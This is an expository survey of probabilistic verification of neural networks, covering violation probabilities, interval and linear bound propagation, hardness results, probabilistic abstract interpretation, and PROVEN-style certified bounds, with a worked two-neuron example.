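# Propagating probability distributions and probabilistic bounds through neural networks

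## What a violation probability is and what can be said about it

Probabilistic verification of neural networks is the study of how likely a network's output is to violate a requirement when its inputs follow a given probability distribution. The randomness may come from noise in a camera image, for example, or from the error of a distance sensor. The subject grew out of the formal verification of neural networks, where the goal is to prove that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output, and it takes most of its tools from there.

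Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, made an early case for asking how likely a network is to fail rather than whether it can fail at all. They argued that because training is itself a random process, a trained network is unlikely to behave correctly on every input, and that a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs may reasonably count as robust. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, add a practical reason. They cite a well-trained image classifier for which more than 90% of small neighbourhoods (radius 2/255) contain a misclassified image. On such a network, a search for one bad input would succeed almost everywhere, without showing how often the network will fail.

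### Network, input distribution and property

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. In the notation of *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a layer takes a vector x, computes Ax + b from a weight matrix A and a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to the result. Most of the verification literature uses ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The value z that enters a neuron's activation function is its preactivation. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a deterministic function f, and all the randomness comes from the input.

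The input distribution is the probability distribution that the analyst assumes for the input X. The property is a condition on the output, and one can nearly always write it as f(x) ≥ 0 for a network with a single output. A linear condition on several outputs, such as "the score of class 3 exceeds the score of class 5", fits into the last layer, as Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, point out; for several conditions at once, take the minimum. The violation probability is then

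p = P(f(X) < 0),

and the output distribution is the distribution of f(X). Papers differ over which side they measure. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, bound the probability that the output is safe, which is 1 − p, and Wang and Tsiotras ask whether the safe probability reaches a threshold. The translation is easy, but it swaps the bounds: a lower bound on the safe probability is an upper bound on p.

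A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons will serve as the running example:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ and x₂ independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and a violation whenever f < 0. It is small enough to solve by hand. If x₁ ≤ 0, at most one of the two ReLU terms is positive, and that term is at most 1, so there is no violation. If x₁ > 0, the two terms add up to x₁ + max(x₁, |x₂|), and a violation occurs when this sum exceeds 1. For x₁ > 1/2 it always does, which makes a violating strip of area 1/2 × 2 = 1. For 0 < x₁ ≤ 1/2 it does so only where |x₂| > 1 − x₁, a set of total length 2x₁, and integrating 2x₁ from 0 to 1/2 adds an area of 1/4. The violating area is therefore 5/4. The input square has area 4, so p = 5/16, or 0.3125.

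### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case verification checks whether f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a region, regardless of how likely each x is. The standard approach is abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. Starting from the input region, it computes at each layer a simply shaped set that contains every value the layer can take. If the output set contains no negative values, the property holds on the whole region. If it contains both negative and nonnegative values, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the negative ones. A verifier is sound if it never gives a false proof or a false counterexample, and complete if it always proves or refutes the property in finite time.

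The simplest shape is an interval for each neuron. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Over the example's whole input square, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2], and f lies in [1 − 2 − 2, 1 − 0 − 0] = [−3, 1].

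The true minimum of f is −1. Interval bounds miss it because they treat the two neurons as if both could equal 2 at the same input, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. Such errors add up from layer to layer. A toy network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) has an exact output range of [−33, 18.89], but interval bounds give [−56, 32].

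Linear bound propagation keeps some of the lost relations by bounding each neuron with linear functions. Suppose a preactivation z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is the identity on this range, and if u ≤ 0, it is zero; either way it is already linear. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and there two lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely. DeepPoly, one method of this kind, takes α = 0 or α = 1, whichever encloses the smaller area, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

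In the example both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLU terms gives

f ≥ 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = −1 − x₁.

The two x₂ terms cancel because the substitution keeps the dependence between them, which interval arithmetic loses. The smallest value of −1 − x₁ on the square is −2, a tighter lower bound than −3 but still below the true minimum. In a deeper network, repeating the substitution from the output back to the input gives linear bounds, two linear functions of x that enclose f everywhere on the region.

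This machinery works well. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, is based on linear bound propagation with slopes tuned by gradient ascent. It combines this with branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts, bounds each part and splits the undecided ones again.

### From worst-case proofs to probabilities

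A worst-case proof on a region R bounds the violation probability p for every input distribution. If f ≥ 0 throughout R, all violations lie outside R, so p ≤ 1 − P(R). For example, on the rectangle with x₁ in [−1, 0] and x₂ in [−1/2, 1/2], both preactivations lie in [−3/2, 1/2], both ReLU outputs in [0, 1/2], and f in [0, 1], so interval bounds prove f ≥ 0 there. The uniform distribution puts a quarter of its probability on this rectangle, so p is at most 3/4. Under a distribution that puts 99.9% of its probability there, the same proof gives p ≤ 0.001. Conversely, if f < 0 is proved throughout a region, the probability of that region is a lower bound on p.

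The interval result [−3, 1] on the whole square proves neither safety nor violation, so it gives only the trivial bounds 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. The same is generally true after a failed proof. The network may violate the property almost everywhere, or it may never violate it and the proof failed because the bounds were loose.

A counterexample is hardly more informative about p. In the example, f = −1 at the input (1, 0), but a single point has probability zero under any continuous distribution. Because a ReLU network is continuous, inputs close enough to (1, 0) also violate the property. Huang and colleagues make the same point for classifiers, where a misclassified input has a neighbourhood of misclassified inputs. If the input distribution has positive density in that neighbourhood, p is positive, but it can be arbitrarily small.

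How much a yes-or-no verdict leaves open is visible in the experiments of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. Two of their test networks have five inputs each, and both violate the same property somewhere, so a worst-case verifier would call both unsafe. In one of them between 8.42% and 13.2% of the input region violates the property. In the other it is between 91.73% and 96.23%. (Both ranges hold with at least 99% confidence.)

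### Why exact computation is hard

The example's exact answer was easy to compute because the network has only two hidden neurons. Each unstable ReLU can be on or off, so a network with k of them may divide the input space into as many as 2ᵏ linear pieces, and an exact calculation needs the volume of the violating part of each piece. This suggests that the problem is hard for larger networks, but it doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Marzari and colleagues provided something close to such a proof.

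If the inputs lie on a finite grid, the violation probability under a uniform distribution is the number of grid points that violate the property, divided by the size of the grid. Counting these points is a #P-complete problem. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, where a computer can check any proposed solution quickly. A fast algorithm for one #P-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and nobody expects one to exist.

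The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula has n clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals (variables or negated variables) to be true. The network has one input per variable, with values 0 and 1, and the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂, q₃, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if some literal is true and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of the n clause values, which equals n exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula, so an output of n counts as a violation. Every satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a #P-complete task.

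Computing the violation probability remains hard when the inputs are continuous. If each input is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], a very steep ramp built from two ReLUs can turn nearly all values below 1/2 into 0 and nearly all values above 1/2 into 1. If a sum above n − 1/2 counts as a violation, the violation probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by the number of all assignments, apart from a small error due to inputs where a ramp is still rising. With steep enough ramps, rounding recovers the count. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) has a related result for the mean squared difference between two networks under uniform inputs. Comparing this difference with a threshold is as hard as a general form of exact weighted counting, even with a single input, and its exact value can take exponentially many digits to write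 down.

Deciding whether p stays below a threshold is not much easier than computing p. An algorithm that could decide this for every threshold could find p by binary search. Huang and colleagues prove that the decision problem is complete for PP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time randomised algorithm can decide with an error probability below one half, though possibly only slightly below.

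All of this concerns the worst case, which does not determine which problems one can solve in practice, as Boetius, Leue and Sutter observe in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2025). The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues built in 2023 took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and gave no answer within 24 hours on networks with five. Boetius and colleagues later cut the time for various benchmark problems from tens of minutes to tens of seconds by splitting the input space and computing bounds instead of exact values.

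### Four kinds of answer

Short of the exact value, a method can return four things, and they differ in what a user may conclude from them.

A guaranteed bound is a lower or upper limit on p that is certain to hold if the method's stated assumptions hold. In the example, "p lies between 0.25 and 0.40" and "p lies between 0 and 1" are both correct guaranteed statements, although the second is so loose that it gives no information about p.

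Some methods replace the output distribution with a simpler one and prove how far apart the two can be. If the approximate probability is proven to be within e of p, adding and subtracting e gives guaranteed bounds on p. Often, though, the proof bounds a distance between whole distributions, and some such distances don't limit the error in the probability of a particular event.

An estimate without such a theorem has no guarantee about its error. Wang and Tsiotras mention a method that computes the output distribution by assuming that the neurons within a layer are independent. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are uncorrelated but not independent. Assuming independence gives a violation probability of 37/128, about 0.289, while the true value is 0.3125. The estimate is fairly close, but we can't tell from the calculation that it is too low, or by how much, and underestimating the violation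 probability is the dangerous error in a safety case.

Confidence bounds come from random samples. If 310 of 1,000 sampled inputs violate the property, a standard inequality puts p between about 0.26 and 0.36, using a procedure that gives wrong bounds in at most 1% of runs. This error rate comes from the random choice of samples and is easy to confuse with p, which is the probability of a violation among the inputs the network will receive. Boetius and colleagues call algorithms of this type "probably sound".

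### Where a guarantee can fail

Guaranteed bounds hold under assumptions, and there are five places to check.

The verifier computes the layer bounds first, and any error in them carries over to every later result that depends on them. If a relaxation is wrong for one activation function, or the code that implements it has a bug, the verifier will count unsafe regions as safe.

The next step is to compute the probability mass of each region. If the region is a box and the inputs are independent, the mass is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which for Gaussian inputs come from the error function. Boetius and colleagues handle correlated Gaussian inputs by writing them as a linear map of independent ones and adding that map to the front of the network. The mass is harder to compute for regions with slanted sides. For general input distributions, Wang and Tsiotras integrate the density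 numerically or use Monte Carlo sampling, but sampling gives a confidence bound instead of a guaranteed one.

Truncation is the third place. A Gaussian input can take any value, but bound propagation needs a bounded region to give useful bounds. Li and colleagues therefore start from a bounded set that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. The resulting bounds on the violation probability stay valid as long as the method counts the excluded probability as undecided. A method that ignores it can be wrong by up to that amount. Even when it is counted, a truncation at 99.999% cannot certify that the violation probability is at most one in a million, because the excluded probability is ten times larger than that.

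The proofs concern real numbers, but both the verifier and the network run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give a minimal example. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. They built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier tested. Without an adversary, the effect should be much smaller, because ordinary rounding can change the verdict only for inputs where f is very close to zero, and the effect on p depends on the probability mass of those inputs. Few methods account for rounding. Boetius and colleagues state that theirs does not, and the rules of the 2026 competition classify counterexamples that hold only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ separately.

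The last assumption is the input distribution, which no analysis of the network can check. With the same example network and exact method, changing only the distribution of x₁ gives a violation probability of 0 if x₁ is uniform on [−1, 0] and 1 if it is uniform on [1/2, 1].

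## Probabilistic abstract interpretation, from programs to neural networks

A feed-forward network is a computer program with assignments and branches but no loops. Computer scientists worked out how to carry distributions through programs long before anyone applied the idea to networks. They developed two methods, both called probabilistic abstract interpretation. One gives guaranteed bounds on the true probabilities, while the other estimates them using the closest approximation.

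### Programs as maps between distributions

Both start from Dexter Kozen's 1981 semantics, a mathematical definition of what a program does. It describes a program as turning the distribution of the input state (the values of all its variables) into the distribution of the output state, whereas the usual view is that a program turns an input state into an output state.

Monniaux (2000), in *Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics*, gives a rule for how each program construct changes the probability distribution over program states. After an assignment, the probability of a set of states W is the earlier probability of the states that the assignment sends into W. A random draw multiplies the current distribution by the drawn value's distribution, since the two are independent. A branch splits the distribution into the part where the condition holds and the part where it fails, sends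 each part through its own code, and adds the results. A loop becomes an infinite sum with one term for each number of iterations.

A program's output probabilities can add up to less than 1 if the program might never stop. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Di Pierro and Wiklicky, 2016) illustrates this with a program that sets x to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If x is 1, the program resets it to 0 and stops. Otherwise, it runs forever. The output is x = 0 with probability 1/2, and the missing 1/2 is the probability that the program never stops. A feed-forward network always stops, so its output probabilities add up to 1.

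A ReLU is the branch "if z < 0 then z := 0". If z is uniform on [−1, 1], the output is 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise uniform on (0, 1]. These rules are exact, but each unstable neuron splits the distribution in two, so k of them can produce 2ᵏ pieces. This makes exact computation impractical, so a coarser method is needed.

### Enclosing the true probabilities

Monniaux replaces the distribution with a finite list of regions, each with an upper bound on probability mass. The list (A₁, c₁), …, (Aₙ, cₙ) represents every distribution that is a sum of n parts, where part i lies inside Aᵢ and has mass at most cᵢ. The regions may overlap. Monniaux first considered disjoint regions but dropped them because an assignment can map disjoint regions to overlapping ones.

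Take this program, with a random input x:

    x := 2x − 1
    if x < 0 then x := 0

Suppose that x has mass at most 0.3 on [0, 1] and at most 0.7 on [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic maps each region through the assignment, and the caps on their mass stay the same, which gives at most 0.3 on [−1, 1] and at most 0.7 on [1, 5]. This is sound because each part of the distribution keeps its mass when it moves and ends up inside the computed region.

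For the branch, the analysis intersects every region with the condition. The interval [−1, 1] contributes [−1, 0) to the first case and [0, 1] to the second, each with the full cap of 0.3, since all of its mass might lie on either side. The first case then sets x to 0. The final list is

- at most 0.3 on the single point 0,
- at most 0.3 on [0, 1],
- at most 0.7 on [1, 5].

The probability of an event is at most the sum of the caps of all the regions that intersect it. For x ≤ 1/2 this sum is 0.6. The bound is correct but twice as large as necessary, because the list no longer records that the first two entries share the same 0.3. If we instead treat the second line as a single ReLU function, which maps [−1, 1] to [0, 1], the list keeps two entries and the bound is 0.3. So how tight the bound is depends on how we divide the program into steps.

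Monniaux tested the method on the sum of four independent draws from [−1, 1], which is simple enough to solve exactly. The analysis divided each draw's range into ten segments, each with a cap of 0.1. The bounds were poor for short output intervals and better for longer ones. Repeating the calculation for the interval [0, 0.2] gives a bound of about 0.26, four times the exact probability of 0.066. For [0, 1], the bound is about 0.47 and the exact value is 0.30. The bounds are loose because the regions grow, even though the caps stay accurate. Each sum of four segments has length 0.8, so many regions overlap a short interval but may have no mass in it. Finer segments tighten the bounds but lengthen the list of regions, which each draw multiplies. Before any merging, four draws give 10⁴ combinations with ten segments each and 10⁸ with a hundred.

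Cousot and Monerau (2012), in a paper also titled *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, generalize this. They imagine that an oracle settles all random choices before the program starts. Each possible outcome is a "scenario", and within a scenario the program has no randomness, so ordinary program analysis applies. For a network with fixed weights and a random input, the scenario is the input.

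The analyst can then simplify in three ways. The first is to replace the program's behaviour in each scenario with a coarser description, such as an interval for each variable. The second is to merge scenarios, adding their probabilities and joining their possible results. Merging all scenarios into one recovers classical abstract interpretation, which has no probabilities. The third is to ignore which scenario led to which result and keep only the distribution of the results.

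The analysis computes lower bounds on the probability that a property holds. As Cousot and Monerau point out, its bound for "x lies in [0, 10]" may therefore exceed the sum of its bounds for "x lies in [0, 5]" and "x lies in [5, 10]". This can happen when the analysis doesn't determine which half x falls in, though it would be impossible for true probabilities. Similarly, if the probability of taking a branch is known only to lie in some range, the analysis keeps every mixture of the two outcomes that the range allows.

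Cousot and Monerau left implementation and experiments to future work. The two papers therefore mainly show that sound analysis of this kind is possible and how to build it from existing analyses. Monniaux's one test gives little evidence of how tight the bounds would be on a large program.

### The closest approximation

Classical abstract interpretation uses two maps. The abstraction map turns a set of states into a simple description, and the concretisation map turns a description back into the set of all states it covers. Applying abstraction and then concretisation can enlarge the original set but never loses a state from it, and soundness depends on this.

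Di Pierro and Wiklicky, who first proposed their framework in 2000, replace the pair with two matrices. A distribution over N states is a vector of N probabilities. Abstraction is a matrix A that maps it to a shorter vector, and the way back is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse G of A. This is the only matrix for which

AGA = A, GAG = G, and both AG and GA are symmetric.

The two products are then orthogonal projections. If the matrix T describes one step of the program, its abstract version is T# = A′TG, where A′ is the abstraction used for the output. This operator expands the short vector with G, applies T, and shortens the result with A′.

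Suppose that a variable takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities (0.4, 0, 0.1, 0.5), and that A adds the first two and the last two to give (0.4, 0.6). The pseudo-inverse G splits each sum evenly and returns (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3). Among all vectors that are constant on each pair, this one has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original, but it lowers the probability of the value 1 from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises that of the value 2 from 0 to 0.2. The method would therefore report half the true risk if 1 is the failure, and a risk that does not exist if 2 is the failure. The sums (0.4, 0.6) are not enough to determine which error has occurred.

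Di Pierro and Wiklicky aim their analysis at the average case, and they write that it does not necessarily err on the safe side. Cousot and Monerau likewise note that the framework gives up the usual notion of soundness. How much this matters depends on the use. In a chapter on *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* and privacy, Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues study how much an adversary can learn from a program's output, and underestimating the adversary's knowledge there is dangerous. It is also dangerous to underestimate a violation probability in a safety case.

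"Closest" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it refers to the Euclidean distance between whole vectors of probabilities. For example, with 20,000 states, a distribution uniform on the first half and another uniform on the second half are only 0.014 apart, yet the event "the state lies in the first half" has probability 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second.

Least squares is better suited to noisy data. Di Pierro and Wiklicky ran 10,000 simulations of a process that starts in one of two states with equal probability and then switches at every step. They used the pseudo-inverse to find out which of 18 candidate models had produced the observed sequences of ten states. Without noise, the method gave weight 1/2 to each of the two correct models. With moderate noise, the correct models still had the largest weights, 0.33 each, but two wrong models had weights of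 −0.12, which cannot be probabilities. Negative weights don't occur when A only adds up the probabilities of groups of states, as in the example above, but in general the closest vector need not be a distribution.

### Networks on a grid

Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, extend the matrix framework to neural networks. They presented the work at a workshop in November 2024 and posted it in March 2026. Their simplest abstract domain records only whether each value is negative, zero or positive. In one example, two inputs are uniform on the integers from −3 to 3, and both neurons of the first layer compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The 49 input pairs fall into nine sign combinations. G spreads the probability of each combination evenly over its pairs, a second matrix adds the two inputs, and A′ groups the sums by sign. The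 ReLU operator then moves the probability of the negative outputs to zero. Both neurons are zero with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7. This result is exact only because the inputs are uniform.

For real-valued inputs, they lay a grid over the space with points 0.01 apart and group the points into squares of side 1. In their two-dimensional example, A reduces 490,000 points to 49 squares. The centre of each square then stands for all 10,000 points in it, so a layer requires only 49 evaluations. This shortcut only approximates the pseudo-inverse, which would spread each square's mass over all its points and require all 490,000 evaluations.

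The running example from the previous section, whose exact violation probability is 0.3125, shows how this differs from a sound analysis. The table lists guaranteed bounds and an estimate, both computed by dividing the input square into equal cells. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which classifies a violation in each cell as impossible, certain or undecided. This amounts to Monniaux's method with the whole network treated as a single assignment. The estimate comes from running the network once at the centre of each cell.

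| Cells | Guaranteed bounds | Estimate from cell centres |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 to 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 25 | 0.080 to 0.480 | 0.280 |
| 49 | 0.184 to 0.469 | 0.327 |

The estimates are much closer to the truth than either bound. The first and third are too high and the second is too low, but a user can't tell that from the right-hand column alone.

Going layer by layer adds another error, because the step between layers averages within each cell. The abstract operator for two functions in a row is therefore not generally the product of their separate operators, although Zhang and Wiklicky state that it is. Suppose x is uniform on {1, 2, 3}, and a program adds 1 and then subtracts 1, while the analysis tracks only the sign. After the first step, all the mass is on "positive", which now covers the values 1 to 4. G spreads it evenly over these four values, so subtracting 1 puts a quarter of it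 on zero, although x is never zero. The equivalent mistake in a sound analysis would only loosen the bounds.

Their one experiment on a trained network uses a handwritten-digit classifier with 887,530 parameters. An image has 784 pixels, so they divide it into 16 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and make each block entirely dark or entirely bright. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cells, whose probabilities they propose to take from the training images. They report that the network is more likely to output "3" when the top-left corner is bright, and "2" or "9" when the bottom-right corner is bright.

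This is a finding about which parts of the image influence the network, and they present it as such. They give no violation probability or measure of error. Either would be hard to get from this grid, because an image of 16 uniform blocks looks like no handwritten digit, and the network's answer on it may have little to do with its answers on the real images in the same cell. At least 25,000 of the cells must also be empty, since the dataset has about 40,000 images.

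The coarse blocks were necessary because a grid with m intervals for each of n inputs has mⁿ cells. Seven intervals per input give 49 cells for two inputs, 16,807 for five and about 280 million for ten. Just two brightness levels for each of the 784 pixels would give about 10²³⁶ cells. The digit classifier's first hidden layer has 25,088 outputs, and describing them jointly would take 2²⁵⁰⁸⁸ cells even if the grid distinguished only zero from positive.

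Storing a separate distribution for each neuron would take very little space, but it would again mean assuming independence, which gave too low a value in the running example. Rosendahl and Kirkeby (2015), in *Probabilistic Output Analysis by Program Manipulation*, warn that analyses that assume independence tend to underestimate extreme outcomes.

### Fitted distributions and clusters

A second paper from March 2026, Zhang and Wiklicky's *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, replaces the grid with descriptions whose size need not grow with the number of inputs.

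The first is a smooth function y(x) fitted to the probabilities of the data points, such as a polynomial or a sum of bell-shaped curves. The operator for a layer f replaces y(x) with y(f⁻¹(x)), so each output gets the probability of the input it came from. The worked example fits three curves to 13 points on a line, trying all 286 choices of three centres, and passes the result through the layer 2x + 1.

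The rule works only if f is invertible. ReLU is not, because it sends all negative values to zero, and many weight matrices aren't either, including the one in the sign example above. The rule is also correct only for probabilities of individual points. A probability density must also be divided by the factor by which the layer stretches space. Without this correction, the layer 2x + 1 doubles the total probability.

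The other description groups the data points into K clusters. K-means clustering represents each cluster by its mean, which carries the mass of the whole cluster, and the layer acts on that point. A Gaussian mixture represents each cluster by a Gaussian with mean μ, covariance Σ and weight w. A layer Ax + b, with weight matrix A, changes the mean to Aμ + b and the covariance to AΣAᵀ, and leaves w unchanged.

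For affine layers, both rules give the correct means, and the mixture rule also gives the correct covariances. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the variances stay at 1/81 each, but by the stated rule the first should become 5/81. ReLU is again the difficulty. If a cluster is uniform on [−1, 1], ReLU maps its mean of 0 to 0, but the true mean after ReLU is 1/4. A violation that occurs only for outputs above 1/2 has probability 1/4 in this cluster, but the k-means estimate is zero.

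Zhang and Wiklicky illustrate the two domains only with affine layers in one and two dimensions, and leave applications to real problems for future work. Using a fixed number of clusters avoids the exponential growth of the grid, but in high dimensions each cluster must represent a very large region, and the paper gives no bound on the resulting error.

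## Guaranteed bounds from a single relaxation of the network

The linear bounds that worst-case verifiers compute also give guaranteed bounds on the violation probability, with almost no extra computation. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method based on this observation, which relaxes the network once and never splits the problem into parts. Their 2019 paper of the same name extended the experiments to convolutional networks.

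### From linear bounds to probabilities

Suppose that the input X always lies in a region R, and that two linear functions enclose the output there, so f_L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ f_U(x) for every x in R. Then

P(f_U(X) < 0) ≤ p ≤ P(f_L(X) < 0).

The bounds hold because f is negative wherever f_U is negative, and f_L is negative wherever f is negative. The three events are therefore nested, so P(f_U < 0) ≤ P(f < 0) ≤ P(f_L < 0).

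In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and p is 0.3125. Since ReLU(s) ≥ s for every s, f ≤ 1 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 1 − 2x₁. This upper bound is negative when x₁ > 1/2, which has probability 1/4, so p ≥ 1/4. The result depends on the slope of the lower line for each ReLU. The slope of 1 used here gives p ≥ 1/4, but a slope of 0 gives only f ≤ 1, and hence p ≥ 0. Both slopes enclose the same area in this example, so minimising the area, as DeepPoly does, does not determine which slope to use.

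The upper bound on p is worse. The first section's lower bound on f, −1 − x₁, is negative on the whole square except the edge x₁ = −1, so it gives only p ≤ 1. This is partly because the relaxation treats the two neurons separately. Since f is concave and equals −x₁ at all four corners of the square, f ≥ −x₁ on the whole square, which gives p ≤ 1/2. No single linear lower bound can do better, because any linear function below f is at most −x₁ at the corners and therefore everywhere on the square. Even the best single relaxation thus leaves a gap between 1/2 and the true value of p.

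### Noise on many inputs

With one relevant input, the probability that a linear function is negative is easy to compute. For an image, f_L(X) is a weighted sum of hundreds of random inputs. If there are only a few independent inputs, one can compute the distribution of the sum exactly by convolving the densities of its terms. For larger numbers, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded variables differs from its mean by more than a given amount.

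Let x₀ be the original image, and let each pixel vary independently within ε of its original value, with that value as its mean. Write f_L(x) = a·x + d, and let m = a·x₀ + d be the value of f_L at the original image. If m ≥ 0, then

p ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)),

where ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If m is negative, the method gives only p ≤ 1. Weng and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric and leave asymmetric noise to future work, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need symmetry, so the formula holds without it.

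A worst-case proof with the same linear function requires m > ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, because every pixel might push the output in the harmful direction. Independent noise mostly cancels out, so m ≥ 4.3ε‖a‖₂ is enough to prove p ≤ 0.0001. If all 784 pixels of an image have weights of equal size, ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂, so the probabilistic proof would allow a noise range ε about 6.5 times as large.

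### How much the certified radius grew

The actual gains were much smaller. Weng and colleagues measured the largest ε for which they could prove p ≤ 0.0001 and compared it with the largest ε that a worst-case verifier could certify. They used classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 values), with pixel values scaled to a range of width 1. The table gives averages over ten images for ReLU networks. CROWN and Fast-Lin both compute the linear bounds, but CROWN adapts the slope of the lower line to each neuron, while Fast-Lin always makes it parallel to the upper line.

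| Network | Worst-case ε (CROWN) | ε for p ≤ 0.0001 (CROWN) | Gain with CROWN | Gain with Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 76.1% | 23.0% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 47.1% | 8.2% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 33.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% | 1.6% |

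Weng and colleagues describe these results as holding with "99.99% confidence". The figure is a guaranteed lower bound, computed without sampling, on the probability that the noise does not change the classification to one particular rival class. Covering every possible misclassification of a digit requires adding up the bounds on the probability of error for all nine rival classes.

An attacker who tries enough random perturbations can still succeed when the bound is 0.0001. In the 2019 experiments, Weng and colleagues drew up to 300,000 random perturbations for each of 100 images. With uniform noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, they found perturbations that fooled one small convolutional network on 25% of the images and another on 91%. A violation probability of 0.0001 would produce about 30 violations in 300,000 draws, so a search can succeed on an image even when p is very small.

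The gain shrinks in deeper networks because the linear bounds depend on ε. A larger ε widens the range of every preactivation, and the gap between the two lines that enclose an unstable ReLU grows in proportion to this range. Each layer adds more of this slack, which lowers m. Once m reaches zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful bound, however favourable the noise is. Weng and colleagues hypothesise a similar explanation.

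The paper's own results support the view that the looseness of the relaxation, more than the noise, limits the certified ε. Weakening the requirement from p ≤ 0.0001 to p ≤ 0.95 raises the certified ε only from 0.05560 to 0.05818 on the two-layer MNIST network, and from 0.00209 to 0.00210 on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. If the noise were the limiting factor, this change would make a large difference. The comparison between CROWN and Fast-Lin also supports this view, since the tighter relaxation more than triples the gain on the two-layer network. Among the convolutional networks, the certified ε grew by a factor of 3.5 for a two-layer MNIST network with arctan activations, but by less than 2% for a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet.

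An independent test found that these radii can be far smaller than the true ones. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, compared PROVEN with a method that only runs the network on random inputs and gives a confidence bound. For a violation probability of at most 0.001 under uniform noise, PROVEN certified ε = 0.013 on the four-layer MNIST network, close to the worst-case value of 0.010. The sampling method certified ε = 0.569, with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. PROVEN took 67 seconds and the sampling method took 535.

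For linear classifiers, where f_L equals f, the sampling method's radii were only about 1.6 times as large as PROVEN's. Hoeffding's inequality can account for most of that factor, because it must also hold for noise that takes only the values −ε and ε. Such noise has a standard deviation of ε, compared with 0.58ε for uniform noise. The relaxation therefore probably causes nearly all of the 44-fold difference on the four-layer network.

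Sampling can also tighten the relaxation itself. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* replaces the guaranteed range of each preactivation with the smallest and largest values observed on random inputs, then computes linear bounds as usual. The method certified radii up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's. But the observed range is never wider than the true one and is usually narrower, so the results hold only with a stated confidence, which was at least 99% in the experiments.

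### The gap in the Gaussian case

Gaussian noise looks even easier, because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. If the noisy image has mean x₀ and covariance Σ, then f_L(X) has mean m and variance σ² = aᵀΣa, and

P(f_L(X) < 0) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This also covers correlated pixels, which Hoeffding's inequality for independent inputs doesn't.

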